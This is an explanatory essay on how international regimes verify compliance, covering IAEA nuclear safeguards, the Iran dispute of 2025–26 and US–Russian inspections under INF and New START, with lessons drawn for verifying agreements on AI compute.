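# How international institutions verify and monitor compliance, why they differ, and what this means for AI

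## What verification, monitoring and standard-setting are

International agreements commit states to do certain things or to refrain from them, and most include a way to check whether the parties comply. Under some weapons agreements, inspectors visit sites and count or measure what they find. Other agreements rely on sensor networks, satellites or governments' reports about themselves, and a few have no checks. A regime is the set of rules, institutions and procedures that states have agreed on for one subject, such as chemical weapons or aviation safety.

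International regimes combine standard-setting, monitoring and verification. Standard-setting is agreeing the technical or procedural rules against which others will measure conduct. Monitoring is collecting information about what somebody does, and verification is using information to judge whether a party keeps a specific commitment. For example, a food authority sets a standard when it decides that restaurants must keep chilled food at or below 5 °C. Recording the fridge's temperature every ten minutes is monitoring, and an inspector who reads the record to decide whether the restaurant has kept the rule is doing verification. The authority can set a limit without sending an inspector, and the owner can log temperatures when no limit is in force, but the inspector needs both a rule and a record.

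Definitions of verification vary. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines it to include gathering information as well as judging compliance. UNIDIR's *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024) also includes both, treating monitoring as the first phase of verification, followed by technical analysis and a verdict. In engineering, the word can mean just evaluating whether a product or system meets a specification or regulation, which is one of the senses recorded by the European Commission Joint Research Centre. Limiting verification to the judgement is useful because some institutions collect a lot of information without judging whether anyone complies.

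### From rule to response

Checking compliance takes six steps. Each step uses the results of the one before it, so an early fault affects every later step.

The chain starts with a rule, which should turn a political aim, such as fewer missiles or safer aircraft, into an obligation precise enough that two people with the same facts would agree on whether somebody had broken it. UNIDIR notes in its handbook that total bans are almost always easier to verify than limits, because a single prohibited item proves a violation of a ban, while checking a limit requires counting. Rules often fail because they are vague, and sometimes negotiators want the vagueness. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a study that draws on the experience of former treaty negotiators, describes wording that each side can read in its own way as a risky technique that helps the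 parties reach agreement but is liable to cause trouble later. A rule can also be checkable and still miss its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cap on the number of operations used to train an AI model. Inspectors might confirm that a developer stayed under the cap, but this would not show whether the cap made anyone safer.

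In most regimes, the next step is a declaration, in which a party formally states what it has and does under the agreement. The party uses its records to report how many items it holds, of what type, where and in what condition. The first declaration sets a baseline, and later ones should be consistent with it. In an example from the UNIDIR handbook, a treaty requires an army of 35,000 to shrink by ten per cent a year. The next declaration should then report 31,500, and a different figure would need explaining. A declaration can be wrong because the party is lying, or because a ministry does not know what its own factories hold. UNIDIR warns that states may leave gaps in the data they declare about satellites, whether unknowingly or dishonestly, and that outsiders may struggle to check the data independently.

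Verifiers therefore have to collect information that does not depend on the declaring party's word. They use the declaration to decide where to look, and they gather images, counts, measurements, samples and interview notes. A state may use its national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and other remote collection), or inspectors may visit in person. A routine inspection is a scheduled or randomly selected visit to a declared site and implies no suspicion. A party demands a challenge inspection when it suspects another party of a violation. Treaties set in advance how easily members can block one. Under a "red light" procedure, the inspection goes ahead unless a treaty body votes against it, while a "green light" procedure requires a vote in favour. When UNIDIR surveyed challenge inspections in 2003, states had seldom used them and had not abused them.

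Data collection fails for ordinary reasons. Most passive sensors cannot see through dense cloud, satellites miss underground activity, hosts delay inspectors at the gate, and hosts can tamper with cameras within their reach. Collectors can also gather more data than they can use in time, and according to the UNIDIR handbook, even the United States has struggled with this. Only a handful of states own the best satellites, so an international body that relies on their images risks its reputation for impartiality.

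Comparison checks the collected information against the declaration and the rule, and produces a list of matches and discrepancies. In some fields "verification" means little more than this step. According to a GHG Institute course page, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the word for checks on the reliability of national greenhouse gas inventories, typically against other bodies' estimates or gas concentrations in the atmosphere. A discrepancy may mean that an instrument was inaccurate, that two offices counted on different dates, that the treaty and the factory's books use different definitions, or that somebody is cheating.

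In the judgement stage, the judges consider the discrepancies and the party's explanation of them, and find that the party complies, that it does not, or that the evidence is inconclusive. They have to distinguish clerical slips from substantial breaches and accidents from deliberate acts, and recognise accusations that rivals make for political effect. UNIDIR says the outcome is often a political judgement, in which monitoring results are one factor among several. The judges may be two governments, which can deadlock, or a council of member states, whose members can vote for their allies. In peer review, experts from other states assess a state and usually make recommendations without penalties, and their advice may be ignored.

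The response to a finding can range from a private query to a demand for correction, a loss of membership rights, a referral to the UN Security Council or, between two parties, the other side's withdrawal. Drawing on a US–Russian missile treaty that collapsed in 2019, Mayhew and colleagues conclude that parties should raise their doubts early and, where possible, in confidence, because positions harden once a dispute is public. Without a response, the other five steps lose much of their value, because a state that does not care whether it is caught has little reason to comply, however good the sensors are.

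### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what the party declared is true, and complete if the party declared everything it should have. Suppose the restaurant owner gives the inspector a list of three fridges, with a temperature record for each. The inspector can check whether the list is correct by opening the three fridges, but this doesn't show whether it is complete, because there may be a fourth fridge in the cellar.

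Correctness is easier to verify than completeness because inspectors have a list to work from. Suppose a country declares 100 sites, five of them falsely. Ten visits to sites chosen at random have about a 42 per cent chance of hitting at least one false entry, and twenty visits about 68 per cent. An inspectorate can calculate this in advance and decide how many visits to make, given its budget and the risk it will accept. No one can do this calculation for undeclared sites, because there is no list to sample from, the number of hidden sites is unknown, and the area to search is the whole country. An inspectorate can prove a declaration incomplete by finding one undeclared site, but it cannot prove a declaration complete, however many searches find nothing.

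The search also takes inspectors to places the state never offered to open, so checking completeness is harder politically as well as technically. Some regimes accept that difficulty and others largely avoid it. Mayhew and colleagues contrast treaties between nuclear rivals, which are mainly about whether declared weapons match the agreed numbers, with the checks that keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, for which undeclared activity is a central concern. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out those civil checks, lists detecting undeclared material or activities "in the State as a whole" among its objectives.

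One way to make the problem smaller is to put a unique tag on every permitted missile. Inspectors then don't need a full count, because any untagged missile they find is a violation. Another is to track a scarce input. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking specialised AI chips through their narrow supply chain over searching for secret data centres. Both methods replace part of the search with a check against a register, which works only if the register is reliable. If tags are forged or chips are smuggled, inspectors have to search for the hidden missiles or data centres again.

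### Missed violations and false alarms

A fridge warms up for a few minutes whenever somebody unloads a delivery. An inspector who treats every reading above 5 °C as a breach will therefore raise false alarms, accusing honest restaurants. If she instead ignores any warming shorter than an hour, she will miss violations such as a fridge that fails for fifty minutes every night. With a given thermometer, a rule that reduces one kind of error increases the other. Better instruments, more sources and more access can reduce both, but they cost money and intrude on privacy.

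In any regime with few violators, false alarms can outnumber correct ones even when the check is fairly accurate. In a hypothetical regime of 150 states, three cheat, and a yearly check catches a cheat 90% of the time and wrongly flags an honest state 5% of the time. The check would flag two or three cheats and about seven honest states, so most flags would be wrong. A flag is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation, and well-designed regimes give the state a chance to provide one before anyone passes judgement.

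Missed violations do less damage than a single year's figures suggest, because inspectors get another chance each year. A violator who faces a 30 per cent chance of detection each year has about one chance in six of going undetected for five years. This calculation assumes that each year's chance is independent, which overstates the odds of detection, since a good hiding place tends to stay good. Even so, it helps to explain why UNIDIR regards complete verifiability as unattainable and unnecessary, and why the IAEA offers governments "credible assurances" but says these are not absolute.

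How much uncertainty to accept is a political choice, because it depends on how much harm a mistake would do and who would suffer it. The usual test in arms control is whether the system can detect a significant violation, with acceptable probability, in time for the other parties to act. According to Mayhew and colleagues, each state defines "significant" and "acceptable" for itself, and the parties agree on a common meaning only through negotiation. These definitions depend partly on the stakes. An error of ten per cent matters far less when there are 4,000 warheads than when there are 100, and once all warheads are supposed to be gone, one or two may matter strategically. The definitions also depend on the relationship between the states. Friendly states tolerate loose checks, but hostile ones may see even a small or unintentional breach as dangerous and want near-certainty, while also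 wanting to keep each other's inspectors away from their own bases.

### Four conditions that may explain the differences

Every regime faces the same six steps and the same two kinds of error, so something else must explain why some send inspectors and others only read reports. Four conditions are plausible explanations, but they are hypotheses that only a comparison of actual regimes can test.

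Membership covers how many parties there are, how well they get along, and whether the states that matter have joined, since no regime can legally verify a state that stayed out. Two rivals can agree to allow each other one visit for each visit they make. Mayhew and colleagues note that such arrangements are more manageable and more reciprocal, though everyone outside them has to trust that the rivals are complying. A regime with many members usually has to treat them all alike, so its inspectors spend most of their effort on states that nobody suspects. One would expect deep inspection in small, hostile groups and less thorough checking in large ones. A large regime with deep inspection would be evidence against the hypothesis.

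Sovereignty, the right of a state to govern its own territory without outside interference, limits what any agreement can demand. Under the sixteen principles of verification that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1988 (reprinted by UNIDIR), verification depends on the explicit consent of the parties and should avoid undue interference in their internal affairs. The hypothesis is that verification goes only as far as states consent to it. This risks being circular, because one can always say afterwards that states accepted what they were willing to accept. To explain anything, the hypothesis needs evidence of reluctance other than the outcome itself, such as the negotiating record or a state's refusal in one field of an inspection that it allows in another.

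Technical verifiability is how reliably inspectors can distinguish a violation from permitted activity with the means available. A large missile stage is easier to verify than a much smaller warhead. Verification is even harder when an item is dual-use, meaning that it has both permitted and prohibited uses, because seeing the item clearly proves little about how it will be used. If technical verifiability determines how strong a verification regime is, regimes should be strong where violations are large or distinctive and weak where they resemble ordinary activity. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, seems to fit this pattern, though there are other possible explanations.

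Domain sensitivity is the military, commercial or political harm that a party would suffer if inspectors or rivals saw the information needed for verification. Mayhew and colleagues call the resulting tension unresolvable, because the information that would give the most confidence is the information states are least willing to share. They suggest that international checks on civil nuclear plants came before comparable checks on weapons because the civil sector is less sensitive, which fits the hypothesis but does not prove it. The standard remedy is managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits, such as shrouded equipment or restricted routes, that protect unrelated secrets. In practice, sensitivity is hard to separate from verifiability, because the harder it is to recognise a violation from a distance, the closer inspectors have to come and the more they see.

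AI makes the comparison urgent because governments may want verified rules on frontier models (AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) before they have tested ways of checking them. Baker and colleagues divide the task into confirming what developers declare about their large-scale use of compute and ruling out undeclared large-scale use. Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. In 2025, they found that many of the technologies for either task did not yet exist or had never faced a serious stress test. Meanwhile, Mayhew and colleagues report that by April 2026 the last arms control treaty between the two largest nuclear powers had expired without a replacement, and they fear that the capacity to negotiate new treaties will fade.

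## Accounting for nuclear material

The IAEA uses safeguards to try to detect whether a state has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. They are separate from the agency's safety standards, which deal with accidents. Most states accept safeguards because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a weapon before 1967. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. People who propose an "IAEA for AI" usually have these safeguards in mind.

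The system tracks nuclear material because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant has to separate it chemically.

### From a country's accounts to a yearly conclusion

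Accounting starts with the state, whose national authority keeps records of the country's nuclear material. Operators divide each plant into areas where they can measure what enters, what leaves and what is there. The state sends the IAEA an initial inventory and then reports every change. It also gives the IAEA the design of each plant, and inspectors compare this with the actual building to look for pipes or rooms missing from the drawings.

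From time to time, usually once a year, the operator measures the whole stock and compares it with the books. The difference is the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 110 kg, it should have 510 kg according to its records. If the measured stock is 508.5 kg, 1.5 kg is unaccounted for.

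At a power reactor, the difference between the records and the physical stock should be zero, since the fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count. Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases nearly always show a difference, because instruments are imperfect and material sticks in the pipes. The error grows with the size of the plant. A reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent has an uncertainty of about 80 kg, enough for several bombs. Book-keeping alone cannot rule out a diversion there, so the IAEA adds more frequent stocktakes and instruments that monitor the process continuously.

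Inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports and then check the material themselves. They count and weigh containers, use radiation detectors to identify the contents from outside, and send small samples to the IAEA's laboratories near Vienna. Once an inspector has measured a container, she can put a seal on it. If the seal is intact at the next visit and surveillance cameras show that nobody moved the container, she doesn't have to measure it again. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge". If continuity is lost, inspectors have to measure the material again.

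Environmental samples can also reveal material that a state has not declared. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the dust for particles of uranium and plutonium. A plant that supposedly enriches uranium to only 5 per cent should not have particles enriched to 60 per cent on its walls. Satellite images help inspectors notice new buildings or unexpected traffic, but show little of what is inside the buildings. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's totals for 2025: nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and more than 24,000 verified seals.

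Each year the IAEA evaluates all the information it has on each state and publishes a conclusion. The usual conclusion is that declared nuclear material "remained in peaceful activities", which is a finding about correctness. The stronger "broader conclusion" is that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To reach it, the IAEA must also have found no indication of undeclared material or activities, so this conclusion is the closest the agency comes to a finding about completeness.

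### How much material, and how quickly

To plan inspections, the IAEA has to decide how large a loss it wants to detect. It uses the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material at which one cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive device. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), 25 kg of contained uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing. Smaller amounts can still be dangerous, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

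Timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should detect a loss of nuclear material. They roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or time in a reactor, such as natural uranium.

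Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state that wants one significant quantity has to empty four of them, perhaps leaving dummies in their place. If an inspector checks *n* of the *N* cans at random, any one of the emptied cans has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping her, and all *d* of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and solving for *n* gives

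*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

For a 90 per cent chance of detection, β is 0.1. The fourth root of 0.1 is about 0.562, so the inspector has to check about 200 × 0.438, or 88 cans. For a 50 per cent chance, she has to check about 32. (The exact figures are 87 and 32.) Raising the chance of detection from 50 to 90 per cent therefore takes nearly three times as much work, which is one reason the agency doesn't aim for high confidence everywhere.

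The state in the example takes whole cans, but it could instead take 80 g from each of 100 cans. An inspector who checked four or five cans at random would then have at least a 90 per cent chance of picking one of them, but she would notice only if her instrument could detect a 4 per cent shortfall. Inspectors therefore combine many quick measurements with a few precise ones. Neither kind detects material that the state keeps in an undeclared store.

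### Iraq and the additional protocol

Iraq, a party to the NPT, left a secret uranium enrichment programme out of its declarations. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found it in order, while some of the enrichment work was going on in other buildings on the same site. Routine inspections didn't cover those buildings, because they took inspectors only to agreed points where declared material was present. One of Iraq's methods was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the 1940s and most experts considered obsolete. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to accept far more intrusive inspections, and IAEA teams uncovered the programme within months.

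The IAEA already had a legal basis for looking further. Iraq's agreement covered all nuclear material in the country, and the agency could request a "special inspection" outside the declared sites. In practice, it concentrated on declared material and sent a large share of its inspectors to Canada, Japan and West Germany, which had big civil nuclear industries and hardly anyone suspected.

In 1992 the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors confirmed that special inspections could extend to places a state had not declared. It also asked states for design information much earlier. A state previously had until 180 days before a new plant was due to receive nuclear material, under the normal rule described in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), but now has to inform the agency as soon as it decides to build.

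North Korea was an early test of the stronger approach. In 1992 the agency's analysis of samples contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated, and in 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of two sites that it thought held waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and the Board reported it to the Security Council. The inspectors had good evidence that North Korea's declaration was incomplete, but they could not make the country open the sites.

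In 1997 the Board approved a model for an additional protocol, a separate agreement that widens what a state must report and where inspectors may go. A state with a protocol in force reports on its uranium mines, on nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, on the manufacture of sensitive equipment and on every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can request "complementary access" to these places, usually at 24 hours' notice. The protocol also allows managed access, so that a company can protect commercial secrets. Inspectors still have no right to go anywhere at any time, and the NPT itself doesn't require any state to accept the protocol.

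### Different agreements, different access

How much the IAEA can find out about a state depends on which agreement the state has with the agency. The agency published its 2025 results in mid-2026. According to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, which closely follows the agency's statement, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verification activities at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. It applied safeguards in 190 states and drew conclusions for 179 of them.

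| Agreement | States in 2025 | What the IAEA can check | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with additional protocol | 138 | Declared material, with wider information and access to look for undeclared activity | All material peaceful in 75 states, declared material peaceful in 63 |
| Comprehensive only | 44 | Declared material, with fewer means of looking for anything else | Declared material peaceful in 32 states, a partial conclusion for Iran, none for 11 |
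| Item-specific | 3 | Only the material, plants or other items under the agreement | Those items peaceful |
| Voluntary offer | 5 | Plants that the state offers and the IAEA selects | Material peaceful, or withdrawn as the agreement allows |

The 11 states without a conclusion all have a small quantities protocol in its original form. These protocols simplify safeguards for countries with little or no nuclear material. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the original 1974 text suspends both the state's duty to submit an initial report on its material and the agency's right to verify anything there. Inspectors therefore could not check a state's claim that it had almost no material. The Board approved a stricter text in 2005, and the agency no longer draws conclusions for states that keep the original.

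The IAEA drew conclusions for 175 states in 2024 and 179 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of states with the old text fell from 15 to 11, so the increase came from better paperwork. The number with the broader conclusion stayed at 75. A state may lack the broader conclusion because it has no additional protocol or because the agency is still evaluating it, so not having one doesn't necessarily mean the state is under suspicion. The agency can't draw any conclusions about three other non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT because they have no comprehensive agreement in force.

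India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and have item-specific agreements. A good result under these agreements means that the listed items stayed in peaceful use, but it does not cover the rest of the country's nuclear programme.

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to the treaty, but it does not require them to accept safeguards on their own material. They voluntarily list some civil plants for inspection and may withdraw them. The treaty permits these five states to have nuclear weapons, so inspections are not needed to show that they have none, but the unequal treatment caused disputes from the start. During the treaty negotiations, West Germany, Japan and other industrial states feared that inspections would expose and burden their companies while sparing American competitors. President Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American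 civil plants to inspection as well, except those with direct national security significance. This addressed the complaint about fairness but did little for verification.

The IAEA sends inspectors to a great many countries that are not enemies of one another, so its safeguards count against the idea that large memberships produce only shallow checks. Sovereignty and domain sensitivity explain the evidence better. Most of the 44 states with only a comprehensive agreement have accepted inspections of their declared material but have not brought the wider protocol into force, and the five nuclear-weapon states exclude their military plants. The first group may not all be reluctant, since some small states lack the staff to deal with a protocol.

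### Deciding whom to inspect more

The IAEA does not inspect all states equally, even those with the same agreement. Its analysts use a method called acquisition path analysis to work out how a state could obtain material for a weapon. A state might divert declared material, misuse a declared plant, build a secret one, or do several of these in sequence. The analysts estimate how long each path would take, using standard processing times for a model undeclared plant that experts from member states helped to define. The IAEA classes a path as near term if it takes two years or less, medium term if between two and five years, and long term if longer.

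The agency then sets a detection goal for each path. Short paths and paths that use the most sensitive material get higher goals, so the agency checks them more often or more intensively. A country with an enrichment plant can expect more attention than one with a single small research reactor, even if neither has a record of violations. Staff choose the combination of inspections, samples and desk research that should meet the goals at the lowest cost.

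When the secretariat developed this approach in the early 2010s, Russia and several other member states objected. They worried that judgements about individual states would become politicised, and that intelligence from a state's rivals would influence how closely the agency scrutinised it. The secretariat published a long clarification in 2014. It maintains that the agency can "differentiate between States without discrimination", because the goals depend on a state's technical capabilities, its safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has already drawn. It adds that the standard comprehensive agreement has always called for concentrating on material that could readily be turned into weapons.

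The agency has the stronger case. Allocating inspections by the amount of material each state held sent so many inspectors to Canada, Japan and West Germany while Iraq was building in secret. Standard times and written procedures also make it harder to favour any state. However, one of the method's inputs is the agency's own earlier conclusion about the state, which is partly a matter of judgement. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the refined method to 45 states, all of which already had the broader conclusion, and for almost all of them the expected number of yearly field activities stayed the same or fell. The objections will be harder to answer when the agency applies the method to states it has doubts about.

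### Iran

Iran has had a comprehensive agreement since 1974. It applied an additional protocol provisionally from 2003 to 2006 and again under its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, but stopped in February 2021. That month it also stopped providing early design information, and the IAEA lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agency has therefore been unable to count Iran's centrifuges since well before the 2025 bombing of the country's nuclear sites.

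An older dispute concerned whether Iran had declared all its nuclear material and activities. In May 2025, the IAEA's *GOV/2025/25, NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* found that Iran had still not credibly explained undeclared material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency linked them to a structured programme that ran until the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* notes that the same assessment contained no evidence of a current illicit programme. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board declared Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.

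Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the attacks hit seven that had contained nuclear material. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent, most of which inspectors had verified. At 60 per cent, the 440.9 kg would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This agrees with the agency's estimate, cited in JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*, that it would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

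Inspectors regained some access for a while. The IAEA and Iran agreed on a procedure in Cairo in September 2025, and by the following February inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once except for a power plant under construction, according to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. They had not visited the bombed facilities. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November 2025, the day the Board asked for an account of the uranium. In early 2026, the agency saw on satellite images that vehicles were regularly driving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, and asked for access. Iran had written a few days earlier that attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It repeated this in its reply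 and added that the tunnel complex had itself been attacked.

Further American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026 and stopped inspections again. By November, the agency had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Sada El-Balad's *مصير مجهول لليورانيوم.. وكالة الطاقة الذرية تكشف مفاجأة مدوية* reports that the agency, in its statement for 2025, found that declared material at Iran's undamaged sites remained in peaceful use but could draw no conclusion about the material at the bombed sites.

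According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, the agency confirmed shortly before the strikes that all of Iran's enrichment was under safeguards. Inspectors had detected the material and reported it publicly, but they lost track of it because of the war and because Iran then refused to report on the bombed sites or let anyone in. The undeclared activities from before the early 2000s are much closer to a failure to detect, since the agency was still trying to reconstruct them two decades later. A new enrichment plant at Isfahan falls somewhere in between. Iran declared it, but the agency had to cancel its first inspection when the attacks began and still does not know exactly where the plant is.

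A missing conclusion also does not prove that Iran has diverted nuclear material. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian outlet Tabnak's publication of the agency's November report, makes this point in its introduction. In remarks quoted in Fakti.bg's *No nuclear weapons found in Iran*, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, similarly said there was no evidence that Iran was building a bomb. But he said he could not confirm that its programme was exclusively peaceful while Iran left the agency's questions unresolved.

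The Board has meanwhile used most of the responses available to it. On 10 June 2026, it voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand full information and access. Russia, China and Niger voted against. On 9 September, it referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia and China can veto any new measures there, so the referral may not change much.

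Before the Board's November meeting, the agency reported that it still could not confirm that Iran had diverted none of its declared material. It suggested "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's other conditions were met. On 18 November, Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reported Grossi as saying that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge of the uranium at the bombed sites for about 18 months. The agency's timeliness goal for the most enriched part of that uranium is one month.

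Any inspectors who return will have to measure the uranium that is left. Some of it may be under rubble, and some may have leaked from broken containers. If the inspectors find less than 440.9 kg, they will not be able to tell from the accounts alone whether Iran took the rest or the bombs destroyed the evidence.

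## Mutual inspection between rival powers

No international body inspects the American or the Russian nuclear arsenal. For about half a century, the two countries checked each other. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how, under the early treaties, each side used satellites, and presumably spies, to count the other's ready-to-use weapons. Under later treaties, each side also declared what it had and let the other's inspectors visit.

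The treaties mainly limited missiles, launchers and bombers, because missile silos and bomber bases are hard to hide from satellites, while a warhead fits inside an ordinary building. They dealt with warheads only through the missiles and bombers that carry them.

### Satellites and the duty not to hide

SALT I, the agreement that began the series in 1972, had no inspections. Each side relied on its national technical means. The two countries added other checks in the 1980s, but the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that national technical means still supply most of the information, while data exchanges and visits help to confirm it.

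The treaties barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites, for instance by blinding or jamming them. Because satellites photograph only what is in the open, the treaties also barred each side from using concealment to impede verification. At a test range, for example, a country could not hide which missile belonged to which launcher. The US State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* lists exceptions for covers at missile bases and for shelters against the weather, since banning those would have disrupted normal operations.

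These duties were a small burden and gave each side's surveillance a legal basis. But satellites could not see into a closed canister leaving a factory or count the warheads under a missile's nose cone, so those checks required inspectors on site.

### At the factory gate

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Inspectors could watch the existing missiles being destroyed, but they also had to check that neither side built more. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages, and both travelled in closed canisters.

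The solution was to check what left the factories. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes thirty American inspectors who lived beside the Votkinsk plant and checked the trucks that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah, and the arrangement lasted thirteen years. Inspectors at a gate don't need to see how a factory works, so the host could protect its production methods. They also don't need to search the country for new missiles if the factory they are watching is the only one that makes them. A second, secret factory would have defeated the method, and only satellites and spies could have found it.

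The American post at Votkinsk continued under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, and closed when the treaty expired in December 2009. Baker points out that the two countries had tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to long-range ones, where the stakes were higher.

### A register of missiles

New START replaced START and took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, with 1,550 warheads counted on them. A further limit of 800 covered launchers and bombers, deployed or not, so neither side could keep a large reserve of empty launchers to fill in a crisis.

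The two governments exchanged a database of the types, numbers and locations of their weapons, and updated it every six months. Between updates, each country had to notify the other within five days of taking a missile out of its silo for maintenance. It also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory, which helped the other side's satellites follow the missile. This partly made up for the loss of the gate post at Votkinsk, though a notification depends on the honesty of the country that sends it.

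Every missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier, which inspectors could read and look up in the database. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the identifiers and the movement notifications helped inspectors account for every delivery vehicle. If the database placed a missile in a silo in March and inspectors found it at a repair depot in April, there should have been a notification of the move. To hide an extra missile, a country would have had to keep its false entries consistent with its notifications, satellite photographs, and whatever inspectors happened to see.

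### An inspection under New START

Each side could make up to 18 visits a year, ten to bases with deployed weapons (Type One inspections) and eight to places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges (Type Two). A Type One visit to a base with missiles in silos went roughly as follows.

1. The inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team would arrive at one of two agreed points of entry. It did not say which base the team wanted to see.
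2. Within four hours of landing, the team named the base. Within another hour, the host had to freeze it. Nobody could take missiles away, open silo doors or start work on removing warheads.
3. At the base, the team chose a deployed missile and used a satellite receiver to confirm that the escorts had brought them to the right silo.
4. Inspectors watched the door open from no more than 50 metres away, and could check that vehicles near the silo were not carrying warheads in or out.
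5. The host usually removed the front section of the missile and prepared it out of sight, in a room that the inspectors had checked and whose exits they could watch or seal.
6. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes, at a distance of no more than five metres, to count the reentry vehicles. These are the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere.

The host could cover the cones as long as the inspectors could still count them. If another object on the missile, such as a decoy or ballast, might have been a warhead, the host had to show that it was not nuclear, which it could do with a neutron detector. The inspectors first took a background reading well away from the missile to set a threshold, then measured the object twice. An average at or below the threshold meant that the object was not nuclear. The test gave only a yes or no answer and revealed nothing about the design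 of the warheads next to the object.

Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota had 24 hours' notice before ten Russian inspectors arrived for its first such visit in August 2011, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START Comes to Minot*. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the negotiations, told the Senate that such visits would also deter cheating, because each side would know the other could uncover differences between its reports and reality, according to the magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

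The strength of that deterrent depended on the size of the violation. Suppose a country with 400 deployed missiles secretly adds one warhead to 40 of them. If the other side uses all ten Type One visits on missiles and checks one each time, it has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one false declaration in a year (1 − 0.9^10), and about 88 per cent in two years. The violation would add 40 warheads, under 3 per cent of the country's limit. If the country overloads only four missiles, the yearly chance of detection falls to about 10 per cent, but it gains only four warheads, which is less of a concern. Since the system only had to catch *significant* violations, this is a respectable result for ten visits.

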